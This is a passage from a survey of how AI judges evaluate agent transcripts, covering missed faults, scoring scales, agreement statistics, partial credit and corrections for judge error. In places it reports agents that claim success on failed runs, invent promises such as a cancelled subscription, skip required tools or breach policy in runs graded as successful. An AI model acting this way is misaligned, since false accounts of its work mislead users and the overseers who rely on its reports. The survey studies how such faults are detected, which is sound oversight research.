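|---|---|---|---|
| Request and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 39% | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Also the system's responses | 7% | +0.81 | +0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | +0.81 | +0.59 |

Seeing the system's responses made faults easier for the judges to spot. It also let them confirm that clean runs were correct, so false fails dropped from 39% to 7%. For example, a judge that sees an order for potassium but not the blood test behind it cannot tell whether the order was right.

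Instructions mattered less here, as changing them while keeping the evidence the same moved paired discrimination by at most 0.10. This result probably differs from Mohammadi's because even the most general clinical instructions asked whether the agent had completed the task correctly and safely, while Mohammadi's reply-focused instructions told the judge to report a fault only if the reply itself gave a reason. Broad instructions seem to do little harm, but instructions that direct the judge away from the agent's steps can make it overlook faults present in its evidence.

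Extra evidence can also make a judge worse if it is incomplete. Shah and colleagues gave judges two documents and asked whether the newer one had replaced the older. From the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. After the researchers added an official-looking record that wrongly listed the older document as in force, Gemini caught only 1 and GPT-5.5 caught 9. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for these two models, but also brought back false alarms. A judge of agents could be misled in the same way if a tool returns an outdated status.

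### False statements in the reply

The step-checking judge was worst at detecting invented promises, even though it had instructions to look for claims the transcript didn't support. The program inserted these promises by adding one of four sentences to a correct reply. The judge caught all 8 promises of a voucher as an apology, but only 1 of the 42 about a replacement, a cancelled subscription or a courier. The +0.18 in the table therefore reflects how often the voucher sentence came up more than any general ability to detect invented promises.

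In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appears in the transcript. The judge checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and passed the run with 92% confidence. A keyword search of its explanations for the 41 missed promises found that 39 discussed the reply and at least 11 mentioned and accepted the invented claim.

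The medical judges had a similar weakness, doing worst on runs where the agent reported a value that contradicted the patient's record. Their paired discrimination on these runs was 0.45 when they were given the full transcript and 0.63 when the agent's reasoning was hidden. Inattention doesn't explain every miss, because in 9 of 40 reviewed explanations for wrongly passed runs, the judge acknowledged the contradiction and still called the run safe.

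Mohammadi's vote of three brought no measurable gain, but failing a run if any of the three votes failed it raised the share of promises caught from 16% to 36%. If 5% of runs were faulty, however, this rule would lower the share of failed runs that were really faulty from 82% to 70%. Voting among different models also gained little, because their errors largely overlap. Combining the six medical judges raised paired discrimination only to about 0.85, from 0.81 for the best judge alone.

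Rules and judges can each catch faults that the other misses. In the medical study, a program that checked each step caught 71% of the faults, a majority of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The benchmark's own checker caught 91%, but it passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, because the resulting orders matched the expected ones. These results don't show how many false fails the step-checking program would add in practice, because the researcher used only clean runs that had already passed it.

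### From inserted faults to real ones

Mohammadi's results come from one simulated desk, two small models and transcripts with a single inserted fault. Tests on longer research tasks suggest that larger models also miss many faults. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) made 472 pairs from the work of agents that search for information and write reports. Fourteen judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, separately scored the original and the faulty version in each pair. A judge succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher.

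The best judge for each kind of fault detected 46% of reasoning faults, 55% of tool-use faults and 48% of faults in the final report. A judge that gives both versions the same grade is counted as missing the fault, and these figures are not directly comparable with those for paired discrimination. When judges scored individual steps instead of the whole transcript, GPT-5.4's detection rate for reasoning faults rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24% to 55%.

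Step-by-step instructions helped much less when judges assessed real failures. In Advani's test on τ²-bench, judges had to tell successful runs from failed ones in which the agent claimed success. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to go through the conversation turn by turn raised its AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.59, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.49 to 0.46. A checklist made almost no difference for either model. These failures did not come from a known list of single edits, and the judges were older than the best available now.

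A judge's inability to see hidden faults matters more when agents make them often. The policy violations that Cao and colleagues found in successful τ-bench runs show that such faults can be common. *Willful Disobedience* gives a milder example, in which an agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. If the answer is right, the final state doesn't reveal the shortcut. On the medical system, by contrast, the step-checking program found a fault in only 9 of the 587 unedited runs that the benchmark had passed. In all nine, the agent correctly decided not to place an order but hadn't looked up the test result that would justify the decision.

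Real agents' replies after a mistake also differ from those in inserted faults. In 75 of Mohammadi's inserted faults, the agent refunds the wrong amount but its reply gives the right one. When Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests, all 20 of its replies about refunds stated the amount it had actually paid, so a judge that sees only the reply might have noticed a wrong amount.

The rule checker found 13 faulty runs among those 60, all of them early stops, which do change the reply. The reply-only judge failed 11 of these 13 runs and 18 of the 47 that the checker had passed. The step-checking judge failed 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The failure rate was therefore higher on faulty runs than on passed runs by 46 points for the reply-only judge and 38 points for the step-checking judge, so the step-checking judge no longer had the large advantage it had on inserted faults.

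With only 13 faulty runs, and the same model acting as both agent and judge, that comparison can't show which judge is better.

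## Pass or fail verdicts and graded scores

Two pass or fail verdicts on the same run either match or don't. Many judges give grades instead, such as 1 to 5, and then agreement can mean several things. Suppose a person gives a run a 3 and an AI judge gives it a 4. If the exact grade matters, that is an error. It may not matter for ranking runs from worst to best, provided the judge grades every run one point too high. For a rough idea of how well the agent did, any grade within a point of the right one may be good enough.

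Graded scores are ordinal. A 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 can be larger or smaller than the step from 1 to 2.

### Measures of agreement between grades

Take five runs whose correct grades are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, on a scale that goes up to 6. Three invented judges grade them in order:

- The generous judge gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, always one point too high.
- The careless judge gives 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, swapping the two runs in the middle.
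- The cautious judge gives 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, avoiding the ends of the scale.

| Measure | What it measures | Generous | Careless | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Share of grades that equal the correct one | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Mean absolute error | Average distance from the correct grade | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Spearman correlation | How well the judge puts the runs in order | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
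| Pearson correlation | How closely the grades follow a straight line when plotted against the correct ones | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Weighted kappa | Agreement beyond chance, with a larger penalty for larger misses | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Concordance coefficient | Pearson correlation, reduced if the grades are too high, too low or too bunched | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Intraclass correlation | Share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between runs | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
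| Wrong verdicts at a pass mark of 4 | Runs that land on the wrong side of the mark | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Ordinary kappa treats every miss alike, while weighted kappa usually penalizes a miss by the square of how far off the grade is. Weighted kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of the judge's average penalty to the average penalty expected if its grades were randomly shuffled among the runs. The generous judge's penalty is 1 on every run and would average 5 after shuffling, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

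The concordance coefficient between correct grades x and judge's grades y is

2 × covariance(x, y) / (variance of x + variance of y + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

For the generous judge, this is 2 × 2 / (2 + 2 + 1) = 0.8 again. The two measures are always equal when the penalties are squared.

Intraclass correlation has several versions. The one in the table treats the judge and the source of the correct grades as two raters, and it also works with more than two. For n runs and k raters it is

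(R − E) / (R + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(J − E))

where R measures how much the grades vary between runs, J how much they vary between raters, and E the variation left over (all three are "mean squares" in the statistical sense). The generous judge has R = 5, J = 2.5 and E = 0, which gives 5/6.

The generous judge gets every grade wrong but has perfect correlations, so reporting only correlations could hide a serious problem. Subtracting a point from every grade would easily fix this, but a similar correction wouldn't help the careless judge. The careless judge is best on five of the seven measures of agreement but gives the most wrong verdicts, because both its errors fall at the pass mark. Anyone who plans to use grades as verdicts should therefore measure the accuracy of the verdicts directly.

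### Student essays graded from 1 to 6

When Dev and colleagues tested RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, they included one graded task, which used argumentative essays by students in 6th to 12th grade from the PERSUADE collection. Besides the changes to layout, wording and length, they ran a test designed for graded tasks. One model wrote new essays aimed at each level from 1 to 6, and a second model checked that each essay matched its intended level.

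| Judge | Exact agreement, average of eight tests | Exact agreement, generated essays | Pearson, generated essays | Mean absolute error, generated essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 58% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 77% | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 66% | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 71% | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Exact agreement can be low while correlation is high if most errors are small, as they were on the generated essays. The published figures imply that 40 of the four judges' 125 grades were wrong, and that at least 38 of those 40 were off by only one level.

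Dev and colleagues report these figures as their results for PERSUADE, but their detailed tables show that the correlations come only from the generated essays. On the other seven tests, correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.97. The generated essays are an easy case because they cover all six levels about evenly, which raises correlations, and because a model confirmed their grades, so a judge scores higher when it agrees with another model.

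In the remaining tests, exact agreement and correlation diverged widely. When judges regraded exact copies of the original essays, exact agreement averaged only 37.5%, but the Pearson correlation averaged 0.86. On paraphrased essays, exact agreement was higher, at 60%, but the correlation was only 0.56.

Claude's results explain the contrast. On the copies, it resembled the generous judge. It put the essays almost in the right order, with a correlation of 0.94, but its grades were off by 0.9 levels on average, and its concordance was 0.74. It graded five or six of the ten paraphrased essays exactly right but missed the others by 2.4 to 3 levels on average.

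Some of those large misses may not be errors. PERSUADE grades measure how well a student writes, and GPT-4o mini, which wrote the paraphrases, may have improved a weak essay. Ten essays are also very few for a correlation, so the 95% interval for Claude's 0.33 on the paraphrases runs from about −0.4 to 0.8.

### Whether grades are less reliable than verdicts

Exact agreement was lower on PERSUADE, where judges chose among six grades, than on HarmBench and FORTRESS, where they gave yes-or-no answers about harmful responses. Dev and colleagues conclude that judges which look stable on pass-or-fail tasks "degrade substantially" when they have to give grades. But a judge guessing at random would be right half the time with two possible answers and only a sixth of the time with six. The figures in brackets are corrected for this with the same formula as kappa, taking chance agreement as one half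 or one sixth.

| Judge | PERSUADE, six levels | HarmBench, two levels | FORTRESS, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% (0.25) | 61% (0.21) | 69% (0.39) |
| GPT-4o | 48% (0.38) | 62% (0.25) | 70% (0.40) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% (0.44) | 62% (0.25) | 63% (0.27) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% (0.43) | 74% (0.48) | 79% (0.58) |
| Average, corrected | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

After the correction, the essays fall between the two pass-or-fail datasets. This result depends on the assumption that a guessing judge would give each answer equally often. If half the essays had the same correct grade, a judge that always gave that grade would be right half the time, and Gemini's 0.44 would drop to 0.06.

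The tasks also differ, since one is grading teenagers' essays and the other is recognising dangerous answers. One way to avoid this problem is to convert the essay grades into pass or fail verdicts. A six-level scale has five possible pass marks, from 2 to 6. A grade gives the wrong verdict at one pass mark for each level it is off. The average share of wrong verdicts across the five pass marks is therefore the mean absolute error divided by five.

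On the generated essays, judges that gave the wrong grade 23% to 42% of the time would have given the wrong verdict only 5% to 10% of the time. On exact copies of the original essays, they would have given the wrong verdict 17% of the time on average. That is the same rate as in the rerun test on FORTRESS and about half the 32% on HarmBench.

This comparison makes judges look a little better on the graded task than they should, because some pass marks are easy. If essays were spread evenly over the six levels, a judge that gave every essay a 3 would be wrong on only 30% of verdicts. A judge might also answer differently if asked directly for a pass or fail. Still, the harness provides no good evidence that graded judging is less reliable in itself. It shows that choosing the right level out of six is harder than choosing correctly between pass and fail. Asking the same judges for both a verdict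 and a grade on the same runs would settle the question, but the harness does not use both scales on any task.

### How many levels to use

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 short texts on three scales. The texts came from six benchmarks, with tasks such as rating the similarity of two sentences, the toxicity of a statement or the quality of a summary. None of the texts were agent transcripts, and none of the scales were pass-or-fail. The table compares the students' average with the models' average.

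| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0-to-5 scale. The evidence against the 0-to-10 scale is fairly consistent, as it came last on five of the six benchmarks. The difference between 0 to 5 and 0 to 100 is small for a sample of 150 texts, and 0 to 100 did better on sentence similarity. Because raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 on the 0-to-5 scale, the study compares the scales' ranges, not how many grades each one has. It therefore offers little guidance on whether a judge should choose among three grades or seven.

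A single judge will probably show lower agreement than the table does, because averaging raters' scores removes some of their individual quirks. On the 0-to-5 scale, the best single model, GPT-4o, reached 0.816, and the weakest, Mistral 7B, reached 0.596.

Changing the scale also changed the judgments. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and compared them. The average intraclass correlation between a model's scores on different scales was about 0.94 for sentence similarity but 0.74 for chatbot answers. So a team that switches its judge from a 5-point to a 100-point scale can't convert its old scores by multiplying them by 20.

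The same data show a weakness of intraclass correlation. On the 0-to-5 scale, the gap between people's and models' scores was 10% of the range for both sentence similarity and summaries, but the intraclass correlation was 0.91 for sentence similarity and 0.58 for summaries. The summaries presumably differed less in quality, so errors of the same size obscured more of the real differences between them. Like precision, intraclass correlation depends on the test set as well as the judge, so a study should report it alongside the average error.

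Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, did vary the number of levels. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here, each text has a hidden quality θ, and the chance that a judge gives it at least grade k is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The threshold βₖ is the quality at which that chance reaches one half, and α describes how sharply the judge separates texts on either side of the threshold. The researchers gave each judge the original prompt and three versions altered slightly with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, then estimated every text's quality from the grades. "Marginal reliability" is the share of the variation in those estimates that reflects real differences rather than uncertainty, and a common minimum is 0.7.

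Seven models judged a set of dialogues. They gave yes-or-no answers on whether each reply was understandable and whether it was grounded in the given facts. They rated naturalness, coherence and engagingness on a three-level scale, then again on five-level and seven-level scales.

| Levels | Criteria | Average marginal reliability | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Understandable | 0.45 | 0.34–0.53 |
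| 2 | Grounded | 0.72 | 0.70–0.73 |
| 3 | The three graded criteria | 0.80 | 0.57–0.87 |
| 5 | The same three | 0.93 | 0.90–0.95 |
| 7 | The same three | 0.93 | 0.81–0.97 |

Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. If quality varies evenly over a range and a perfect judge sorts texts into k equal bands, the bands preserve 1 − 1/k² of the variation. That is 75% with two levels, 89% with three, 96% with five and 98% with seven. Even with a perfect judge, then, going from three levels to five helps noticeably, but going from five to seven hardly helps.

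A judge can have high marginal reliability and still be wrong. On image tasks with 11 levels, Choi and colleagues found values of 0.80 to 0.96 even though the judges' scores had almost no correlation with people's, so the judges were consistently measuring something other than what people measured.

The study covers text and images but no agent transcripts, and its results don't apply to every question about an agent. Item response theory assumes that grades reflect a quality that varies smoothly, which is reasonable for a question like "Was the report well written?" But "Does the shop have an order for the cheapest kettle?" has only two possible answers, so a judge that correctly answers yes or no loses no information by using two levels.

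### Turning grades into verdicts

Of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested, NNetNav's had the lowest precision, at 52.5%, with 82.4% recall. It passes web runs that it rates 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers' own single-prompt judge, which answers yes or no, reached 67.7% precision using the same model.

The two judges receive different evidence, so the pass mark may not be the only reason their results differ. If NNetNav passed only runs rated 5, its precision could rise or fall, depending on how many of the runs rated 4 had really succeeded. Lù and colleagues kept the pass mark from the original design. A team with its own labelled runs could instead try every pass mark and pick the one with the best balance of false passes and false fails.

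Reducing a graded score to pass or fail discards how far the run was from the pass mark. If the mark is 4, runs rated 3 and 1 both fail, even if the first needed only one more click. Small variations in grading can also change the verdict. When kaiqi repeatedly graded one exchange with GPT-4.1, the score switched between 3 and 4, which would change the verdict at that mark. A team that saves the original grades can change the mark later or have a person review borderline runs.

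Other systems discard information deliberately. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to find and combine software tools. Its judge reads the task, the tool results and the final answer, then answers YES, PARTIAL or NO to three questions: whether the answer completes the whole request, whether its claims match the tool results, and whether those results contain enough evidence. PARTIAL means that at least half of the required items are in order. Only YES counts, so confusing PARTIAL with NO does not affect the result.

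The judge agreed with human labels on 100 transcripts 89%, 83% and 81% of the time on the three questions. Yue and colleagues merged PARTIAL with NO before calculating these figures, so they don't show how well the judge tells those two levels apart. The figures are also hard to interpret without the share of YES labels.

Yue and colleagues then combine the three yes-or-no results into a graded reward. A run gets 1.5 if all three are YES and at most 0.5 if any is not. A run gets 0 if the agent had enough evidence but made unsupported claims, even if the answer looks complete. The published accuracies imply that all three results are right on between 53% and 81% of runs, depending on how much the errors overlap. The reward can still be correct on some of the other runs, because several combinations of results give the same reward.

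### Adding up partial credit

The simplest form of partial credit gives 0 for nothing, 1 for part of the task and 2 for all of it. *ALRM* (Gaboardi dos Santos, Khadraoui and colleagues, 2026) used this scale for agents that control a simulated robot arm. Three judge models compared each agent's actions with a correct sequence and voted on the score. The researchers added up the points over 54 tasks, divided by the maximum of 108 and called the result a success rate. These are three of the agents when they control the arm by writing code.

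| Agent | Tasks scoring 0 | Scoring 1 | Scoring 2 | Reported success rate | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0 | 8 | 46 | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 29 | 25 | 73.1% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 31 | 23 | 0 | 21.3% | 0% |

DeepSeek completed no tasks but has a success rate of 21.3%. Gemini finished fewer than half of its tasks, although its rate suggests that it usually succeeds. When only finished tasks count, the three agents rank in the same order, but the gap between Claude and Gemini is twice as large.

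The calculation also counts a 1 as half of a 2, whichever part of the task the agent completed. That is reasonable for "put the lemon and the peach in the trash", but in a task with three objects, an agent that moves one and an agent that moves two both get a 1.

Counting completed subgoals gives a finer-grained score. Wang and colleagues use this method in OSWorld-Pro, the desktop benchmark whose tasks have about nine dependent subgoals each. They argue for it because a check of the final file gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth. They report the share of tasks in which an agent completed every subgoal and the share of all subgoals completed, leaving out subgoals that people had labelled infeasible.

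| Agent | Tasks with every subgoal completed | Subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.8% | 92.8% |

Each of the four Claude models finished more tasks than any of the three GPT models but completed fewer subgoals. This can happen if the GPT models get further on the tasks they don't finish. If every task had the same number of subgoals, Luna's unfinished tasks would be missing about a quarter of their subgoals, and those of Opus 4.8 about 60%. Someone who plans to finish the work by hand might therefore prefer Luna, while someone who wants to leave the agent alone might prefer Opus 4.8.

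GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge. Wang and colleagues are somewhat reassured that it ranked four other models above itself, but it did so only on finished tasks. On subgoals, the top three models all belong to the judge's own GPT family. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the GPT models may really get further before they fail, but a check for bias should cover every score a benchmark reports.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed system of partial credit. It gives an agent a machine-learning paper and asks it to write code that reproduces the experiments. For each of 20 papers, the researchers worked with one of its authors to break the task into a tree of requirements. The branches end in a total of 8,316 criteria, about 416 per paper, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

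The judge marks each criterion as pass or fail. Some criteria cover whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper's. Each branch then gets the weighted average of the scores below it, and the average at the top is the final score. People set the weights by importance. Starace and colleagues could have counted only matching results, but included the other criteria so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve.

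People graded attempts at five papers by hand to test the judge, which was built on OpenAI's o3-mini. It reached an F1 of 0.83 against their grades and cost about $66 per attempt, while a human expert needs tens of hours. The F1 measures accuracy on single criteria, so the final score can be much more or much less accurate.

A graded score can be more accurate than the verdicts behind it because errors cancel. Suppose an attempt meets five of ten equally weighted criteria, and the judge wrongly passes two and wrongly fails two. The final score is still 50%, which is correct, even though four of the ten verdicts are wrong. A researcher who compared only final scores would miss these errors. A developer who used the verdicts to decide what to fix would work on two criteria that were already met and overlook two that weren't.

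Errors cancel fully only when there are as many false passes as false fails. Suppose a judge is wrong on 17% of the criteria the agent met and 17% of those it didn't. An attempt that deserves 20% will then score about 30%, because it has many more unmet criteria to pass by mistake than met criteria to fail by mistake. An attempt that deserves 80% will score about 70% for the opposite reason. With 416 equally weighted criteria and independent errors, random variation would be only about two points, so the score would look precise even though it was about ten points off.

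The real judge can't have been that lenient with weak attempts. The lowest-scoring agent in Starace and colleagues' main test averaged 2.6%, below the 17% that such a judge would give an empty attempt. This is partly because an attempt without a script to run its code automatically fails every criterion about running the code or matching results. The error rates from the five hand-graded papers therefore may not apply to much weaker or stronger attempts. A better test would also compare the judge's final scores with those from human graders, from the weakest attempts to the strongest.

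### When part of a task is worth something

Pass or fail suits tasks where only the finished result has value. The kettle run reached two of its three subgoals, so it would get a graded score of 67%, but the user still has no kettle. An agent that stops partway can even leave the user worse off than if it had done nothing, for example by booking an outbound flight but no return, or by moving only half of a company's customer records to a new system.

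A pass or fail verdict also has a clear meaning. Anyone can check whether the order exists, so false passes and false fails are easy to count. A grade of 3 means little until someone defines it, and two judges who define it differently can give the same work different grades even when they notice the same things.

Partial credit makes sense when the finished parts are useful on their own and their value adds up. An agent that correctly renames 90 of 100 files has saved its user most of the work, provided it lists the ten that are left. Reproducing four of a paper's five experiments is also useful. Graded scores also suit qualities that vary by degree, such as the clarity of a report.

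Partial credit can also be justified as a measure of progress. If every agent fails a hard task, pass or fail verdicts can't show which one came closest or whether a new version has improved. Subgoals used this way don't need to be valuable to the user, but the resulting score should not be called a "success rate" because it measures progress.

Developers can often get both a pass or fail verdict and a graded score, as they do with the Universal Verifier and OSWorld-Pro. For a task with several parts, a judge can pass or fail each part separately, with some marked as essential. The run then succeeds only if it passes every essential part, regardless of its average across all parts. In the kettle task, placing the order would be essential, but sorting the list would not, because the agent could have found the cheapest kettle another way. Anyone who wants to weight the parts differently can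 still use the separate verdicts.

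## What judge errors do to success rates, rankings and training

When a success rate comes from a judge's verdicts, the judge's errors shift it in a predictable way. If b is the agent's true success rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-pass rate, the measured rate is

s = b·r + (1 − b)·f

Suppose a judge passes 83% of successful runs (r) and 15% of failed runs (f), which is close to the GPT-4o judge's record on web runs. An agent that succeeds on 40% of its tasks then scores 0.40 × 0.83 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 42.2%. An agent that succeeds on 20% scores 28.6%, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 13.6 points in the judged scores.

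The weaker agent gains more because it has more failed runs for the judge to pass by mistake. With these error rates, the judge overstates the success rate of every agent whose true rate is below 47% and understates it for every agent above 47%. Near 47%, the two kinds of error cancel, so the agent's score is accurate even though the judge gets individual runs wrong.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that a judge always shrinks the gap between two agents' success rates by the same factor, r − f, which statisticians call Youden's J. Here the factor is 0.68, so a true gap of 20 points is measured as 0.68 × 20 = 13.6 points.

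This holds only if the judge makes errors at the same rates for both agents. If it passes 30% of the weaker agent's failed runs instead of 15%, that agent scores 40.6% and the gap nearly disappears. Differences this large do occur. The GPT-5-mini judge, for example, was more lenient towards the strongest phone agent.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for b gives a correction:

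b = (s − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges. A team estimates r and f on transcripts that people have labelled, then uses them to correct the judge's success rate on the other transcripts. For the weaker agent, the corrected rate is (0.286 − 0.15) / 0.68 = 20%, which matches the true rate.

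The correction assumes that the human labels are right, that r is larger than f, and that the judge has the same two error rates on the new runs as on the labelled ones. The share of successes may differ between the two sets. If the judge is more lenient with the weaker agent and the team doesn't know it, the correction turns the measured 40.6% into 37.6%, still far from 20%.

Dividing by r − f also magnifies every error in the inputs. When r − f is 0.68, an error of one point in the measured rate becomes about 1.5 points in the corrected rate, and when it is 0.10, the error becomes 10 points. The correction can give impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero. One of the judge's two error rates for that catalogue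 was estimated from only three labels.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly judge errors can distort a comparison between two models. Mistral Large judged their answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
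|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ (described below), separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the models' scores with one shared set of error rates made a wrong result worse, and the interval made it look like strong evidence. Fiedler therefore recommends reporting r, f and J separately for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. This check is not enough when models are nearly tied. In mathematics, the two models were nearly tied and their J values did not clearly differ, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

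### Combining a few labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is

share of labelled runs that people passed + λ × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled runs − judge's pass rate on labelled runs)

Suppose human reviewers pass 41% of 200 labelled runs. The judge passes 44% of those runs and 42% of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled runs were a little easier than average. Multiplying the two-point gap by a weight λ of 0.67 and subtracting the result from 41% gives an estimate of 39.7%. The weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. For a useless judge it approaches zero, and the estimate then relies on the human labels alone.

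*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives narrower intervals than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference needs labelled runs with the same success rate as the runs being scored. If a team labels runs by an agent that succeeds 40% of the time and uses those labels to estimate the success rate of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, PPI++ gives about 31%, while Rogan–Gladen gives 20%.

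Rogan–Gladen can reuse old labels for a new agent if the judge's error rates are the same for that agent. PPI++ works even if the error rates differ, but it needs fresh labels for every agent. Since error rates often differ between agents, fresh labels are the safer choice for important comparisons.

### How many transcripts to label

The uncertainty of the Rogan–Gladen estimate has three sources: the n runs that only the judge graded, the m₀ labelled failures and the m₁ labelled successes. Its variance is approximately

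[ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − b)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + b²·r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

The table shows how many labelled transcripts are needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points, calculated with this formula and its counterpart for PPI++. The calculation assumes that the agent's true success rate is 40%, that the labelled transcripts are a random sample of its runs, and that the supply of judged runs is unlimited.

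| Judge's recall | False-pass rate | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14% | 370 | 210 | 140 |
| 83% | 15% | 370 | 440 | 200 |
| 70% | 40% | 370 | 3,900 | 340 |

The judge in the top row resembles the best phone judges and saves more than half of the labelling. With the judge in the middle row, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and averaging the human labels. Lee and colleagues show that, in general, a judge that is equally good on successes and failures must be right on at least 85% of each for the correction to be more precise than averaging the human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons met the condition for their data, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. The correction can still be worthwhile for a weaker judge if the same labels are reused for many agents.

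Real benchmarks have a limited number of runs. With the good judge and 1,000 unlabelled runs, PPI++ needs about 170 labels and Rogan–Gladen about 510. If a team measures two agents separately, it needs roughly twice as many labels for each agent to get an interval of plus or minus 5 points on the difference between them.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. This is a special case because the judge passes 30% of runs and its false-pass rate is also 30%, so the corrected success rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it. If the same judge passed 50% of runs, their formula would require nearly 900 labels.

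An interval should also account for chance variation in both the runs and the labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a judge that decided whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. People labelled 164 pairs, and the judge graded 65,704. The researchers repeatedly redrew the set of papers and the judge's two error rates, applied the correction each time, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

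Showing labellers the judge's verdict pulls their labels towards it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, and the paper acknowledges this bias. Labellers should not see the verdict before they label.

Most of these methods also assume that a team chooses the runs to label without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends them to rankings where earlier results determine what people compare next. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides a software library, GLIDE, with a case study on agent transcripts judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

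### When agents change places

Lù and colleagues' web data contain real ranking reversals. The table compares two agents' success rates as judged by people, by the benchmarks' own checkers, and by GPT-4o with page text.

| Benchmark | Agent | People | Checker | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 17.4% | 47.8% |
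| | Qwen2.5-VL | 21.7% | 17.4% | 34.8% |
| WorkArena++ | GPT-4o | 18.4% | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 13.8% | 11.5% | 14.9% |

People ranked GPT-4o ahead of the other agent on all three benchmarks. The judge and the checkers both reversed that order on WebArena and WorkArena++, and the checkers also scored the two agents as tied on VisualWebArena. A judge and a checker can therefore agree on a wrong ranking.

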